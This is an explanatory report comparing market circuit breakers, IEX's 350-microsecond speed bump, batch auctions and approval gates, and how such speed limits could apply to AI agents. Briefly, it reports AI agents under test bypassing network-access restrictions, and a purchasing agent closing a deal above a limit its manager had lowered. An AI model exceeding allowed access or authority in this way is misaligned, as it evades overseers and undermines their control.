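# Circuit breakers and speed bumps between human-paced and machine-speed actors

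## What are circuit breakers and speed bumps, and whom do they slow?

Circuit breakers and speed bumps are rules meant to slow fast, mostly automated activity. Both come from financial markets. The US stock exchanges have a circuit breaker that stops trading in every share for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 7 per cent below its previous close. One of those exchanges, IEX, also has a speed bump that delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second), whatever the market is doing. The halt lasts about two and a half million times as long as the delay.

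Researchers have since proposed similar rules for markets in which AI systems buy and sell for their owners, and some people also advocate forced pauses in military and cyber response. Here, "speed limit" means any imposed halt, delay or gate on how fast an actor may act. How much a speed limit affects an actor depends on how fast the actor already was. A delay of 350 microseconds can decide which of two trading programs gets a share at the old price, but it is too short for a person to perceive.

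### Four devices

A **circuit breaker** stops activity for a set time once a measured quantity crosses a preset threshold. Across the US stock market, a fall in the S&P 500 of 7 or 13 per cent in a day triggers a 15-minute halt, unless it comes in the last 35 minutes of trading, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The halt binds people and programs alike, although it matters more to someone who has to sell within those 15 minutes than to someone with no plans to trade. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls AI companies, argues that the exchange halt is valuable because its rules were written while everyone was calm, so nobody has to make the decision in a panic.

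A circuit breaker differs from the "kill switch" of recent AI debates, which IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* defines as a mechanism that shuts an AI agent down before it can do more damage. A bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026 would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to halt them. Somebody still has to decide to use a kill switch, and the idea includes no rule for when the system restarts.

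A **speed bump** is a fixed delay that applies at all times, without a trigger, to every message or order or only to some kinds. US regulation keeps the delay very short in practice. Staff guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, treats a delay of less than one millisecond as negligible, so other trading venues must still honour prices subject to it, according to a summary by the law firm Parker Poe (2016).

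Whether a speed bump slows everyone equally depends on its design. Zhu (2022), a dissertation on speed bumps, describes the IEX delay as covering all inbound and outbound trading messages, but the exchange exempts itself. Its computer receives price data from other exchanges without the delay and can therefore update prices before it executes a trade, as IEX explains in *The Speed Bump*. Zhu also found that a very similar speed bump on another exchange, NYSE American, had very different effects, which he traced to a few differences in design, so the length of the delay alone does not determine who gains.

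**Periodic batching** replaces continuous trading with a series of auctions. An ordinary exchange handles orders one at a time as they arrive, so a trader who is a microsecond ahead trades first. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Cramton, Budish and Shim proposed that exchanges collect orders for an interval such as a tenth of a second, then match the whole batch at a single price. Their 2013 draft suggested one second. The auctions run on a fixed timetable that is the same for everyone, and an order waits anywhere from almost no time to the full interval, depending on when it arrives.

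Batch auctions reduce the advantage of being slightly faster. Suppose auctions run every 100 milliseconds, news breaks at a random moment, and one program responds a millisecond sooner than another. The faster program reaches an earlier auction only if one falls within that millisecond, which happens about one time in a hundred. Otherwise both orders land in the same batch and compete on price. A person who needs a third of a second to respond gains little from batching at this interval, because three or four auctions have already cleared by then.

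An **authorisation gate** makes certain kinds of action wait until a named person approves them. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) suggest stop-points for consequential steps such as a purchase, or a bid above a certain value. They concede that these stop-points reduce speed and scale. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose that a person verify AI agents' outputs, including code they run, payments and external messages, before these affect real-world systems.

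A gate holds an action for as long as the person takes to decide, whether that is a minute or a weekend. Reid and colleagues also describe a milder arrangement, the clearance period, which delays a deal so that the people responsible can step in before it goes through. If they are asleep, the deal eventually goes through, whereas a gate would keep blocking it.

Of these devices, the gate slows firms the most unequally. It adds no delay for a firm whose staff already approve every action, but a firm whose software would otherwise have acted alone is delayed by the full time a person takes to respond.

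### Advice-only and autonomous actors

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) distinguish AI used as a tool, which produces an output when a person asks for one, from AI agents, which act towards a goal with limited human oversight. Speed limits affect whoever uses the system, so the distinction here is between users. An advice-only actor is a person, firm or state that uses AI for advice while people decide on and carry out every action. An autonomous actor is one whose AI systems act without waiting for a person.

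Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* distinguishes software that checks an invoice from software authorised to pay it. In an advice-only firm, the software compares the invoice with the order, flags a wrong price and recommends payment or refusal. A clerk reads the recommendation and makes the transfer, so no money moves while the clerk is away. In an autonomous firm, the software runs the same checks and then makes the payment itself. People decide beforehand which suppliers it may pay and how much, and they may review the accounts afterwards.

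Decisions made in advance can become outdated. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Partway through several days of talks with the seller's agent, the manager realises she meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The purchasing agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. If the manager had made the purchase herself on the software's advice, her correction would have taken effect.

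Most organisations will fall between the two types. Reid and colleagues treat autonomy as a matter of degree, measured by how far an agent can decide on and execute actions independently. A firm might let its software pay small invoices but keep a gate on large ones, which makes it advice-only for the large ones. A gate on every action would turn an autonomous actor into an advice-only one, at least formally. Reid and colleagues also warn that agents can produce work faster than people can review it. A clerk who approves 500 payments an hour, for example, has about seven seconds for each.

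### How long things take

Latency is the time between an event and an actor's response to it. The figures in the table below range from a fraction of a millisecond to half a year, and they vary in quality. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, took typical latencies for automated trading from earlier literature. They also timed a newer kind of system, TradingAgents, an open-source program in which several language models act as analysts and managers and debate before choosing a trade. Their figure for TradingAgents is the median of five runs in its fastest configuration, so it is a lower bound.

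For human reaction time, the table uses a blink as a rough substitute for a measured response. In *A NYSE Speed Bump You Weren't Aware Of*, Bollerman puts IEX's 350-microsecond delay at one-thousandth of the time it takes to blink. He co-founded the exchange and was arguing for its delay, but only the order of magnitude matters here. For a considered decision, the 15-minute market halt is an official allowance, which may be more or less time than people need. The trading firm Optiver says in *5 things you should know about* that the halt is meant to let market participants stop and assess the situation.

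The last two rows come from institutions. In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI bypassed restrictions on their network access. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. The SEC took longer to rule on IEX's application to become a stock exchange. The application was already before the SEC when CFA Institute's *IEX Exchange Application* (2015) appeared on 1 December 2015, and WatersTechnology's *Slowdown Showdown* reports that the SEC approved it on 17 June 2016.

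| What happens | How long it takes | Source and kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading program responds | under 0.0001 seconds | Wang and Saxena, from earlier literature |
| IEX holds up an order | 0.00035 seconds | IEX, design value |
| Other trading algorithm responds | under 0.1 seconds | Wang and Saxena, from earlier literature |
| Person blinks (stand-in for human reaction) | about 0.35 seconds | Bollerman, implied by a comparison |
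| Group of language models decides on a trade | over 240 seconds | Wang and Saxena, measured |
| Traders reconsider during a market halt | 15 minutes | Optiver, allowance set by rule |
| Company works out what odd network traffic means | about two months | Rosenbacke and colleagues, one case |
| Regulator rules on a new exchange | over six months | CFA Institute and WatersTechnology, one case |

The IEX delay is more than three times as long as a high-frequency trader's entire response but makes no practical difference to a person. The row for language models is an exception to the pattern of fast machines and slow people. Someone who reads a headline and clicks "sell" can act minutes before TradingAgents does, so autonomous actors do not always respond in microseconds. An advice-only firm using the same program would wait the same four minutes for advice, then wait for its own trader to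 act. Faster models would shorten only the wait for advice.

### Three purposes

People defend speed limits for at least three reasons, and an argument for one of them often passes for an argument for another.

One purpose of a circuit breaker is to stop a runaway interaction, in which automated systems respond to each other and a small disturbance grows. Reid and colleagues give the example of a market such as energy retail, with a few sellers and many AI agents shopping for consumers. One seller cuts its price slightly, and many agents switch to it. The seller raises its price to cope with the demand, the agents all switch to the next-cheapest seller, and the cycle repeats. A circuit breaker interrupts this loop by stopping the trades that feed it. This works even if nobody uses the pause to think, although the loop may start again when trading resumes if nothing else has changed.

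Another reason to delay orders is to protect slow quotes from fast traders. A quote is a standing offer to buy or sell at a stated price. When the price of a share moves on one exchange, quotes elsewhere are briefly out of date, and a trader who gets the news first can trade against them at their owners' expense. Traders call this latency arbitrage. IEX built its delay largely to prevent it. While a fast trader's order sits in the delay, the exchange's computer re-prices the orders that customers have asked it to keep in line with the wider market. "Slow" here means slower by microseconds, which is too little time for the customer to do anything.

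The remaining reason for a pause is to give people time to decide, so it has to last long enough for someone to notice a problem, understand it and act. The same pause may also damp a runaway loop. Reid and colleagues recommend mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting market action, both to slow feedback loops and to give sellers, regulators and other agents more time to respond. But a pause long enough to calm a loop of programs may be far too short for a regulator. A 350-microsecond delay can fully protect against stale quotes without giving people any time to act, and a 15-minute halt, which does give them time, does nothing about stale quotes on an ordinary afternoon. Evidence that a device works for one purpose is therefore weak evidence that it works for the others.

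### Limits on action and limits on development

All of these devices limit how fast systems act, but much of the public argument in 2026 about slowing AI concerns how fast companies develop new models. In June the AI company Anthropic called for a system that would let governments and developers decide together to slow or temporarily pause AI work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to pace itself. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, he said explicitly that he did not mean halting the training of models. He wanted companies to take adequate time over safeguards and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. In October a group of university researchers went further, proposing that for perhaps ten years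 chip makers stop producing chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Two of them set out the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

Even the ten-year stop would not slow a system already in use. Rodriguez (2026) observes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that if developers stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT or Claude exactly as they do today. Software that pays invoices within seconds would also keep working at the same speed. An authorisation gate on payments would slow that software immediately but leave every laboratory free to train its successor.

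## Do trading halts calm a falling market?

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell 22.6 per cent. The Reagan administration set up the Brady Commission to find out why, and the commission suspected that a hedging strategy called portfolio insurance had contributed. As share prices fell, funds using the strategy had to sell more and more stock index futures, contracts whose price follows a stock index, and their selling pushed prices down further. Kodres notes in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* that later studies questioned how much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash.

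The commission recommended halting trading in shares and futures at the same time, because traders shut out of one market would otherwise move to the other. It hoped a pause would give people time to think clearly and keep prices from overshooting, but it did not expect a halt to reverse a fall in the market.

### Choosing the threshold

US exchanges adopted a market-wide circuit breaker in 1988, and it first tripped on 27 October 1997. The Dow fell 554 points that day, more than the 508 points it lost in the 1987 crash, but the index had more than tripled since then, so the fall was only 7.2 per cent. It still crossed both thresholds then in force. Connault (2020), in *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)*, a post for the exchange IEX, reports a consensus that the halt had been needless. The exchanges raised the first threshold to 10 per cent. On 6 May 2010 the Dow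 fell as much as 9.2 per cent during the day without tripping the breaker, and the consensus then was that a halt would have been better.

The exchanges then narrowed the thresholds again and replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500. The present thresholds, set at falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent, date from 2013. Each can trip only once a day, so after a first halt the index's loss can grow from 7 to 13 per cent without another halt. The 7 per cent threshold tripped four times in March 2020. The other two had never tripped when Vereckey interviewed Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, for *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Chen told her that regulators had designed these rules largely by intuition and trial and error.

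### The Flash Crash of 2010

The best-documented case of a very short halt occurred during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the futures regulator, reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a post on the blog Can Turtles Fly, reprints their summary.

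Traders had been nervous since the morning because of the European debt crisis. By 2.30 p.m. standing orders to buy the E-Mini, the most active futures contract on the S&P 500, had dropped from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2.32 a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The group had set the program to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. The last time the group made a sale of that size, it mixed manual orders with programs that took account of price and time, and needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

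High-frequency traders probably bought many of the first contracts. But these firms rarely hold more than three or four thousand at once, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 to reduce their holdings. In the same minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts in all, a third of the market's volume. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although other investors had arguably not yet absorbed what it had already sold. The price fell 3 per cent in four minutes. Then, in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth, trading over 27,000 while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Standing orders to buy shrank to $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 per cent.

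At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-Mini trades, paused the contract for five seconds. The pause was meant to prevent a chain of stop-loss orders, which become sell orders once the price falls to a level the customer has chosen. If the latest trade would trigger enough of them to push the price outside a preset range, the exchange's software stops trading first. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) gives that range as six points either way for the E-Mini, roughly half a per cent of its price. The same mechanism had halted trading several times during the financial crisis of autumn 2008.

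When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to climb. If the pause helped, it did so without removing the original seller. The fund had sold only about 35,000 of its contracts by 2:45, and its program kept selling until about 2:51 while prices rose. According to the final report, selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the five seconds. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with the recovery of the whole stock market, but it was assessing its own system. Nobody can say whether buyers would have returned at 2:45:33 without the pause, when the price was already more than 5 per cent lower than it had been four and a half minutes earlier.

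Five seconds is too short for most people, let alone a committee, to work out what is going on, so the pause acted on the loop between programs. Acting on that loop is the first of the purposes given for speed limits. The loop may have formed without any program behaving abnormally. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's records of individual trades, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded that day much as they had on the three days before.

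Individual shares fared worse than the futures, partly because of pauses in trading firms' own systems. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy had set their software to stop automatically so that people could assess the market before trading resumed. During a pause, staff had to check whether the price data were wrong, how much the firm had already lost, and whether the exchanges might later cancel some of its trades. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew completely. Others went back to trading by hand but could follow only some of their usual shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

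Sell orders kept arriving, many of them stop-loss orders from small investors. With real buyers gone, these orders executed against "stub quotes", placeholder prices that market makers post to meet a duty to quote and don't expect anyone to use. Some shares sold for a penny. In 20 minutes, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at least 60 per cent away from the securities' starting prices, and the exchanges cancelled all of these trades after the close.

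The CME's pause stopped buyers and sellers together, so both gained time. A firm that switches off only its own software also gains time, but it leaves everyone still trading with one fewer buyer.

### Price bands and the morning of 24 August 2015

The 2010 crash led to halts for single shares. That June the SEC approved a pilot scheme under which exchanges paused trading in a share if its price moved more than 10 per cent in five minutes, as a speaker explained at a CFTC (2010) meeting. In May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement called limit up-limit down, described in its *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. The exchanges phased it in from April 2013.

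Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, describe how "limit up-limit down" works. Each share may trade only within a band around a reference price, which is based on its average trade price over the last five minutes. Suppose the reference price is $100 and the band is 5 per cent. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $95 while buyers are bidding less, the share enters a "limit state". Trading continues if traders accept or withdraw the offers at $95 within 15 seconds. Otherwise the share's home exchange declares a five-minute pause across all markets, then reopens trading with an auction. The reference price changes once the average has moved by at least 1 per cent, so a share can fall a long way without a pause if it falls slowly enough.

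This design is meant to separate momentary gaps from lasting moves, and Moise and Flaherty, who worked at the SEC, found some evidence that it does. Most limit states ended within the 15 seconds. After a full pause, prices tended to return inside the earlier band, which suggests that many of the moves came from a temporary lack of buyers or sellers. Compared with the 2010 pilot, pauses were less frequent among large, heavily traded shares, where they occurred on 18 per cent of days, and more frequent among the rest. The bands did not reduce the number of cancelled trades, which the study used as a proxy for plainly mistaken ones, compared with the pilot. A disproportionate share of the problems occurred in the first 15 minutes of the day.

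The opening on Monday 24 August 2015 was an extreme example. SEC staff examined it in *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces their main findings. Before the stock market opened, the E-Mini had fallen 5 per cent, the most its overnight rules allowed. At 9.30 heavy selling hit a market with few standing orders. In exchange-traded funds (ETFs) and similar products, the volume on offer near the current price was more than 90 per cent below normal, while trading volume was five to nine times its usual level, or more.

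An ETF holds a basket of shares and trades like a share. Trading firms normally keep its price close to the value of the basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. On the morning of 24 August 2015, many of these firms could not tell what the baskets were worth. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) uses people in its opening process on volatile days, and by 9.35 it had opened only 38 per cent of the S&P 500 companies listed there. Fund prices plunged while many of the underlying shares were not trading, which set off 1,278 halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. More than 80 per cent of the halts involved exchange-traded products, according to an SEC official in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*.

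Late openings cannot explain all the discounts. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump*, notes that a large fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 traded at a similar discount, although it held no NYSE-listed shares. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, trace the ETF halts to a spike in volume as buyers and sellers withdrew. They also find that funds whose prices usually followed the S&P 500 closely were more likely to halt.

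The direction of the price moves is stronger evidence against the bands. Nadig reports that 60 per cent of the halts came while prices were recovering from their lows. The bands are symmetrical, so a fund that had fallen too far and then recovered quickly could trip the upper one. Anyone who had sold near the bottom and wanted to buy back had to wait five minutes, and so did the traders whose buying was correcting the price. The SEC staff's figures show what went wrong, but they cannot show how far prices would have fallen without the bands.

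### Why a coming halt moves prices

A halt can affect prices before it starts. As the price nears the threshold, traders who fear being locked in sell sooner, which pushes the price even closer to it. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the mechanism. It uses a mathematical model of a stock market to compare how prices behave with and without a circuit breaker.

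The argument is that the prospect of a halt makes shares riskier to own, even if nothing about the companies has changed. An investor who can trade at any moment is willing to hold a large position because she can reduce it if the news gets worse. During a halt she has to keep whatever she holds, so she wants to hold fewer shares when it begins. Other investors want the same, but someone has to own the shares, so the price must drop until someone is willing to. That drop makes a halt more likely, which gives the remaining holders another reason to sell.

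In the model, prices therefore become more volatile as they near the threshold, large falls become more likely relative to large rises, and the probability of a halt rises at an accelerating pace. These effects occur even if investors don't panic. The breaker also lowers prices in general, since investors allow for the chance of a halt from the start.

To test the model, Chen and colleagues used records of individual E-Mini trades from 2013 to 2020 to measure how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. As the distance shrank, volatility and trading volume rose and downward moves became more likely, and the rise in volatility accelerated near the threshold. These results fit the model, but a market that has just fallen 5 or 6 per cent would probably be volatile under any rule, and there was no US market without a breaker in those years for comparison. The fall alone could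 explain the rise in volatility more easily than it could explain the acceleration near the threshold.

Other theoretical work is more favorable to halts. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) describes work by Greenwald and Stein on buyers who care about what a share is worth. These buyers may stay out of a plunging market even when they see a bargain, because they can't tell what price they will get. A halt gives them time to gather information and an auction in which to use it. Whether a breaker helps may then depend on who responds more strongly, the holders who sell early to avoid being trapped or the buyers who return because trading has stopped.

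Sifat and Mohamad found the evidence on the magnet effect mixed. Market-wide halts are so rare that most studies had to use halts in single shares or futures. Rules also differ between exchanges, so a result from one may not apply to another. Changing the trigger might weaken the effect. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* found, in a model, that a halt triggered by how violently prices are moving draws the market towards it less than one triggered by how far they have fallen.

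### China's four-day experiment

China's circuit breaker, introduced on 1 January 2016, was an unusually direct test of whether trading halts calm a falling market. It followed a summer in which the country's main share index, the CSI 300, had lost 45 per cent in three months. A 5 per cent move in the index, up or down, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move ended it for the day.

*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, gives the times of the halts. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index had fallen 5 per cent by 1.12 p.m., which halted trading. Less than seven minutes after trading resumed, the fall reached 7 per cent and the market closed. On 7 January the first halt came at 9.42 a.m., 12 minutes after the opening. The index reached the 7 per cent limit at 9.58, about a minute after trading resumed.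 The regulator suspended the breaker from the next day. The market had lost more than 10 per cent of its value in four trading days.

These times alone do not prove a magnet effect, since bad news could have produced the same pattern. Jian and colleagues therefore used second-by-second prices of index futures to compare the days with a breaker to a control period without one, in which the index also moved far enough to have triggered a halt. With the breaker in force, sudden price jumps became more likely as the index neared the threshold, but in the control period the distance to that level made no significant difference. Traders' demand for immediate trades rose before the halts, while the supply of standing orders to meet it did not.

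In two of the study's other tests, ordinary volatility and the chance that the next price move would be downwards stayed fairly stable as a halt approached. The magnet effect appeared only in the jumps. The paper also states that no major economic news broke during the four days, and its interpretation depends on this. With only two days of halts, one overlooked piece of bad news would matter a great deal.

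The choice of thresholds probably made matters worse. After the first halt in China, a further fall of two percentage points would stop trading until the next morning, so anyone who might need to sell that day had good reason to do so as soon as the market reopened. In the US, the index must fall another six percentage points after the first halt to cause a second, which also lasts only 15 minutes. Chen told Vereckey that a tight threshold is most likely to backfire in a market where large moves are common, because prices then often come close enough to the threshold to cause extra volatility. He would have given China wider limits than the US instead of the narrower ones it chose.

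### The four US halts of March 2020

As the COVID-19 pandemic spread, the 7 per cent breaker tripped four times between 9 and 18 March 2020, but the US market did not repeat the Chinese collapse. Kodres cites the NYSE's account that on three of the four days the market stayed near the 7 per cent level for most of the remaining session. On 16 March it traded around that level until noon and later fell almost twice as far, but never reached 13 per cent.

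Researchers disagree about what the halts contributed. The stock exchanges' industry body published a favourable study based on detailed records of trades and quotes from around the four halts. It found that, on average, returns stabilised, trading costs fell and selling pressure eased after trading resumed. Traders also tended to hold back from aggressive orders just before a halt, the opposite of what the magnet effect predicts. But the exchanges run the halts and have an interest in showing that they work. Panics also often subside within about a quarter of an hour whether or not anyone stops trading, so a simple before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that the halts helped.

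*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* tries to address that problem with a difference-in-differences design, which measures the change around an event and subtracts the change in a comparison group that did not go through it, to remove the effect of whatever would have happened anyway. The study found that just after the market reopened, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But trading volume also rose, and the halts especially supported purchases of the shares that had been hit hardest. The paper concludes that the halts helped stabilise the market despite making trading conditions worse at first. Because a market-wide halt affects every US share that day, this result depends on how well the chosen comparison group stands in for unaffected shares.

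The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because trading can be expensive in the first minutes after a halt and cheaper later. Both found that the balance between sellers and buyers improved. They disagree more sharply with Kodres, who saw large falls accelerate towards the threshold and took this as a sign of the magnet effect. The news, which was getting worse by the day in those weeks, could also have caused the acceleration.

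Chen told Vereckey that the market would probably have been fine without the halts, because the data showed no obvious signs of dysfunction as the S&P 500 neared the threshold. He thinks regulators should look for direct evidence of disorderly trading before halting it, instead of relying on the size of a fall. Such evidence was plain in May 2010, when nearly all the buyers disappeared from a major futures contract. In March 2020, investors had an obvious reason to think that companies were worth less, and a pause could not change that.

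### What people do in the quarter of an hour

During a market-wide halt, exchanges stop matching orders, but traders can still enter, change or cancel them. Each share's home exchange then reopens it with an auction at a single price. Connault uses the halt of 9 March 2020 to show how far buy and sell orders can overlap before that auction. Just before one large fund reopened, the highest bid was $205 and the lowest offer was $187. Those orders would have matched at once in ordinary trading, but during the halt they waited for the auction, with about 25,000 shares to buy and 25,000 to sell overlapping on either side of $193.

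The auction removes most of the advantage of speed, as periodic batching does. An order that a person spent ten minutes deciding on enters the same auction as one that a program sent in the first second. Programs still have some advantages. During the halt, the public data feed that combines prices from all exchanges carried almost no updates, and only traders who subscribed to the exchanges' own feeds could watch the orders build up. On Nasdaq, new orders peaked in the same second that the exchange first published the imbalance between buyers and sellers, and few people could have read that message and responded so fast.

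Connault looked for signs of human decisions and found a few, such as moments when many orders disappeared together while nothing else happened in the market. He notes that computers don't need 15 minutes to run an auction, and leaves it to traders to say whether the time is useful. The firms' own pauses in 2010 give a better idea of how people might use it. Fifteen minutes is useful for checking data, adding up losses and deciding whether to keep trading. An advice-only trading firm could also consult a group of language models, which takes about four minutes to reach a view, and still leave the decision to a person.

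Some of the benefit of a halt goes to institutions that are not trying to trade. Kodres explains that a halt lets the clearing house, which guarantees futures trades, check whether its members can pay and call for more money from those with losses. It also lets overloaded systems catch up. She argues that if traders began to doubt that their orders were going through properly, the mistrust could do more damage than the falling prices.

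Buyers who can wait also gain, since a halt gives them time to look for bargains and an auction in which to bid for them. Small investors with stop-loss orders gain if the halt comes before their orders reach a market with almost no buyers, as many did in 2010. Halts hurt people who have to sell immediately, perhaps to repay a loan, and those who sold at a discount beforehand because they feared a halt would stop them from selling.

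### When the index is asleep

The market-wide breaker is triggered by falls in the official S&P 500, which can lag behind the market because it values each share at its last eligible trade, or at the previous day's close if the share has not yet opened. On 24 August 2015 the index showed a fall of 5.2 per cent, below the breaker's 7 per cent threshold, so trading was not halted, although a calculation from live trades put the fall at 8 per cent. On 9 March 2020 the largest fund tracking the index had fallen more than 7 per cent by around 9:10 a.m., before the official opening. The halt came at 9:34:13, more than four minutes after live prices would have triggered it.

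The longer trading hours introduced in 2026 widen this gap. Under the rule as Connault described it in 2020, the index provider calculates the official value only between 9.30 a.m. and 4.20 p.m. A crash at 3 a.m. would not trigger a halt, so overnight share trading needs some other trigger for a market-wide halt. Futures have long traded at night under a different rule, which sets a limit that prices may not pass. In 2015 and early 2020 the limit was 5 per cent up or down. The E-Mini reached it on 24 August 2015, and trading in it paused from 9.25 a.m. until shares opened at 9.30.

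Even with a working trigger, a halt at night would help people less than one in the afternoon. A 15-minute pause at 3 a.m. doesn't help a New York investor who is asleep, but trading software can use the full 15 minutes.

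## How does IEX's 350-microsecond delay work, and whom does it protect?

IEX's speed bump is a coil of optical fibre 38 miles long. Traders connect to the exchange at a data centre in Secaucus, New Jersey, and the computer that matches their orders is about three miles away in Weehawken. Every order, change or cancellation passes through the coil to reach that computer, which adds 350 microseconds. Replies are delayed by the same amount, so a trader waits at least 700 microseconds to find out whether an order has traded.

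Price data from other exchanges skip the coil, so IEX's computer can reprice certain waiting orders before delayed incoming orders reach the exchange. This exception matters more than the coil, because if everything were delayed equally, the fastest trader would still arrive first.

*IEX's Speed Bump and Its Effect on Adverse Selection* (Peng, Guo and Meng) explains that IEX needs about 300 microseconds to learn that a price has changed elsewhere and move its customers' orders to the new price, and that it added 50 microseconds as a margin. These times are short because the big exchanges all keep their computers in northern New Jersey. Signals take 185 to 341 microseconds to travel between their data centres, according to *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Rosenbaum, 2026), a federal appeals court ruling on the delay.

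### One trade, microsecond by microsecond

Suppose the highest bid for a share on any US exchange is $10.00 and the lowest offer is $10.02. A pension fund has an order at IEX to buy 1,000 shares. The order is a midpoint peg, which the exchange keeps halfway between the best bid and the best offer, so the fund is bidding $10.01. Then heavy selling on another exchange pushes the best bid down to $9.96 and the best offer to $9.98.

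The fund's bid should now be $9.97, but it stays at $10.01 until IEX's computer changes it. A fast trader who sells to the fund at $10.01 and buys the shares back elsewhere at $9.98 makes three cents a share, or $30, with very little risk. The prices are invented, but the response times in the table are those Peng and colleagues use to calibrate their model of the exchange.

| Microseconds after the fall | Without the delay | With the delay |
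|---|---|---|
| 0 | Best bid drops to $9.96, best offer to $9.98 | The same |
| 100 | Fast trader's order arrives and sells to the fund at $10.01 | Fast trader's order is held up in the coil |
| 300 | IEX's computer is ready to reprice the fund's bid, but the fund has already bought | IEX's computer lowers the fund's bid to $9.97 |
| 450 | Nothing further | Fast trader's order arrives and finds no buyer at $10.01 |

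The delay protects the fund because it is longer than the 200 microseconds by which the fast trader would otherwise beat IEX's computer. With a delay of only 150 microseconds, the trader's order would arrive after 250 microseconds, still ahead of IEX's computer, and the fund would lose the same $30.

Response times vary from one trade to the next, so Peng and colleagues model the race probabilistically. Each side needs a minimum time to respond plus a random extra. If the extra is equally variable on both sides, the fast trader's chance of winning is ½e^(−λh), where h is the exchange's head start and λ is larger when response times are more consistent. The chance is one half with no head start and falls exponentially as the head start grows. Peng and colleagues set the minimum times at 100 microseconds for the trader and 270 for IEX. The coil adds 350 microseconds to the trader's time, which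 gives IEX a head start of 100 + 350 − 270 = 180 microseconds, and they put the trader's chance of winning below 5 per cent.

### Symmetric or asymmetric?

The result changes if the order at $10.01 is an ordinary limit order, whose price stays where its owner set it. Suppose it belongs to a market maker whose program detects the fall and sends a cancellation. Without the coil, the cancellation takes 120 microseconds to reach IEX and the fast trader's order takes 100, so the cancellation arrives 20 microseconds too late. The coil adds 350 microseconds to both, bringing them to 470 and 450, so the cancellation is still 20 microseconds too late.

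The IEX design can accurately be called symmetric or asymmetric, depending on the type of order. Scholars who call it symmetric are thinking of a race between two traders. The coil delays every trader's messages equally, so it cannot change who wins. Those who call it asymmetric are thinking of the pension fund's order, which IEX's computer reprices while the fast trader's order is still in the coil.

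A market maker cannot use the time an incoming order spends in IEX's coil to cancel a quote, because the cancellation is delayed too. Only IEX's own repricing can take effect before the order arrives. This distinction bears on the common complaint that IEX's prices are "phantom liquidity" because they can change while an order waits. Peng and colleagues add that disappearing quotes are much older than IEX. Under an earlier system for routing orders between US exchanges, a market maker who received an order from another exchange had up to 30 seconds to respond and could then cancel it. That was long enough for a person to act, and more than 85,000 times as long as the IEX delay.

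### Predicting the next price

The coil protects the pension fund only if the fast trader waits for the price to change, and there are often earlier signs that it will. Suppose eight exchanges show a best bid of $10.00. As sellers use up the bids, the number still showing $10.00 drops to five, then two, then zero, at which point the national best bid falls. A trader who recognises the pattern can send a sell order a millisecond before that happens. The order reaches IEX's computer 450 microseconds later, more than half a millisecond before the national best bid falls, so the fund's bid has not yet moved.

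A longer coil could in principle solve this, but it would have to delay orders several times as long. IEX instead chose to make its own predictions. Peng and colleagues report that the share of midpoint orders that suffered adverse selection, trading just before the price moved against them, rose from 3 per cent in January 2014 to 11 per cent in July. That November, IEX introduced its "crumbling quote signal".

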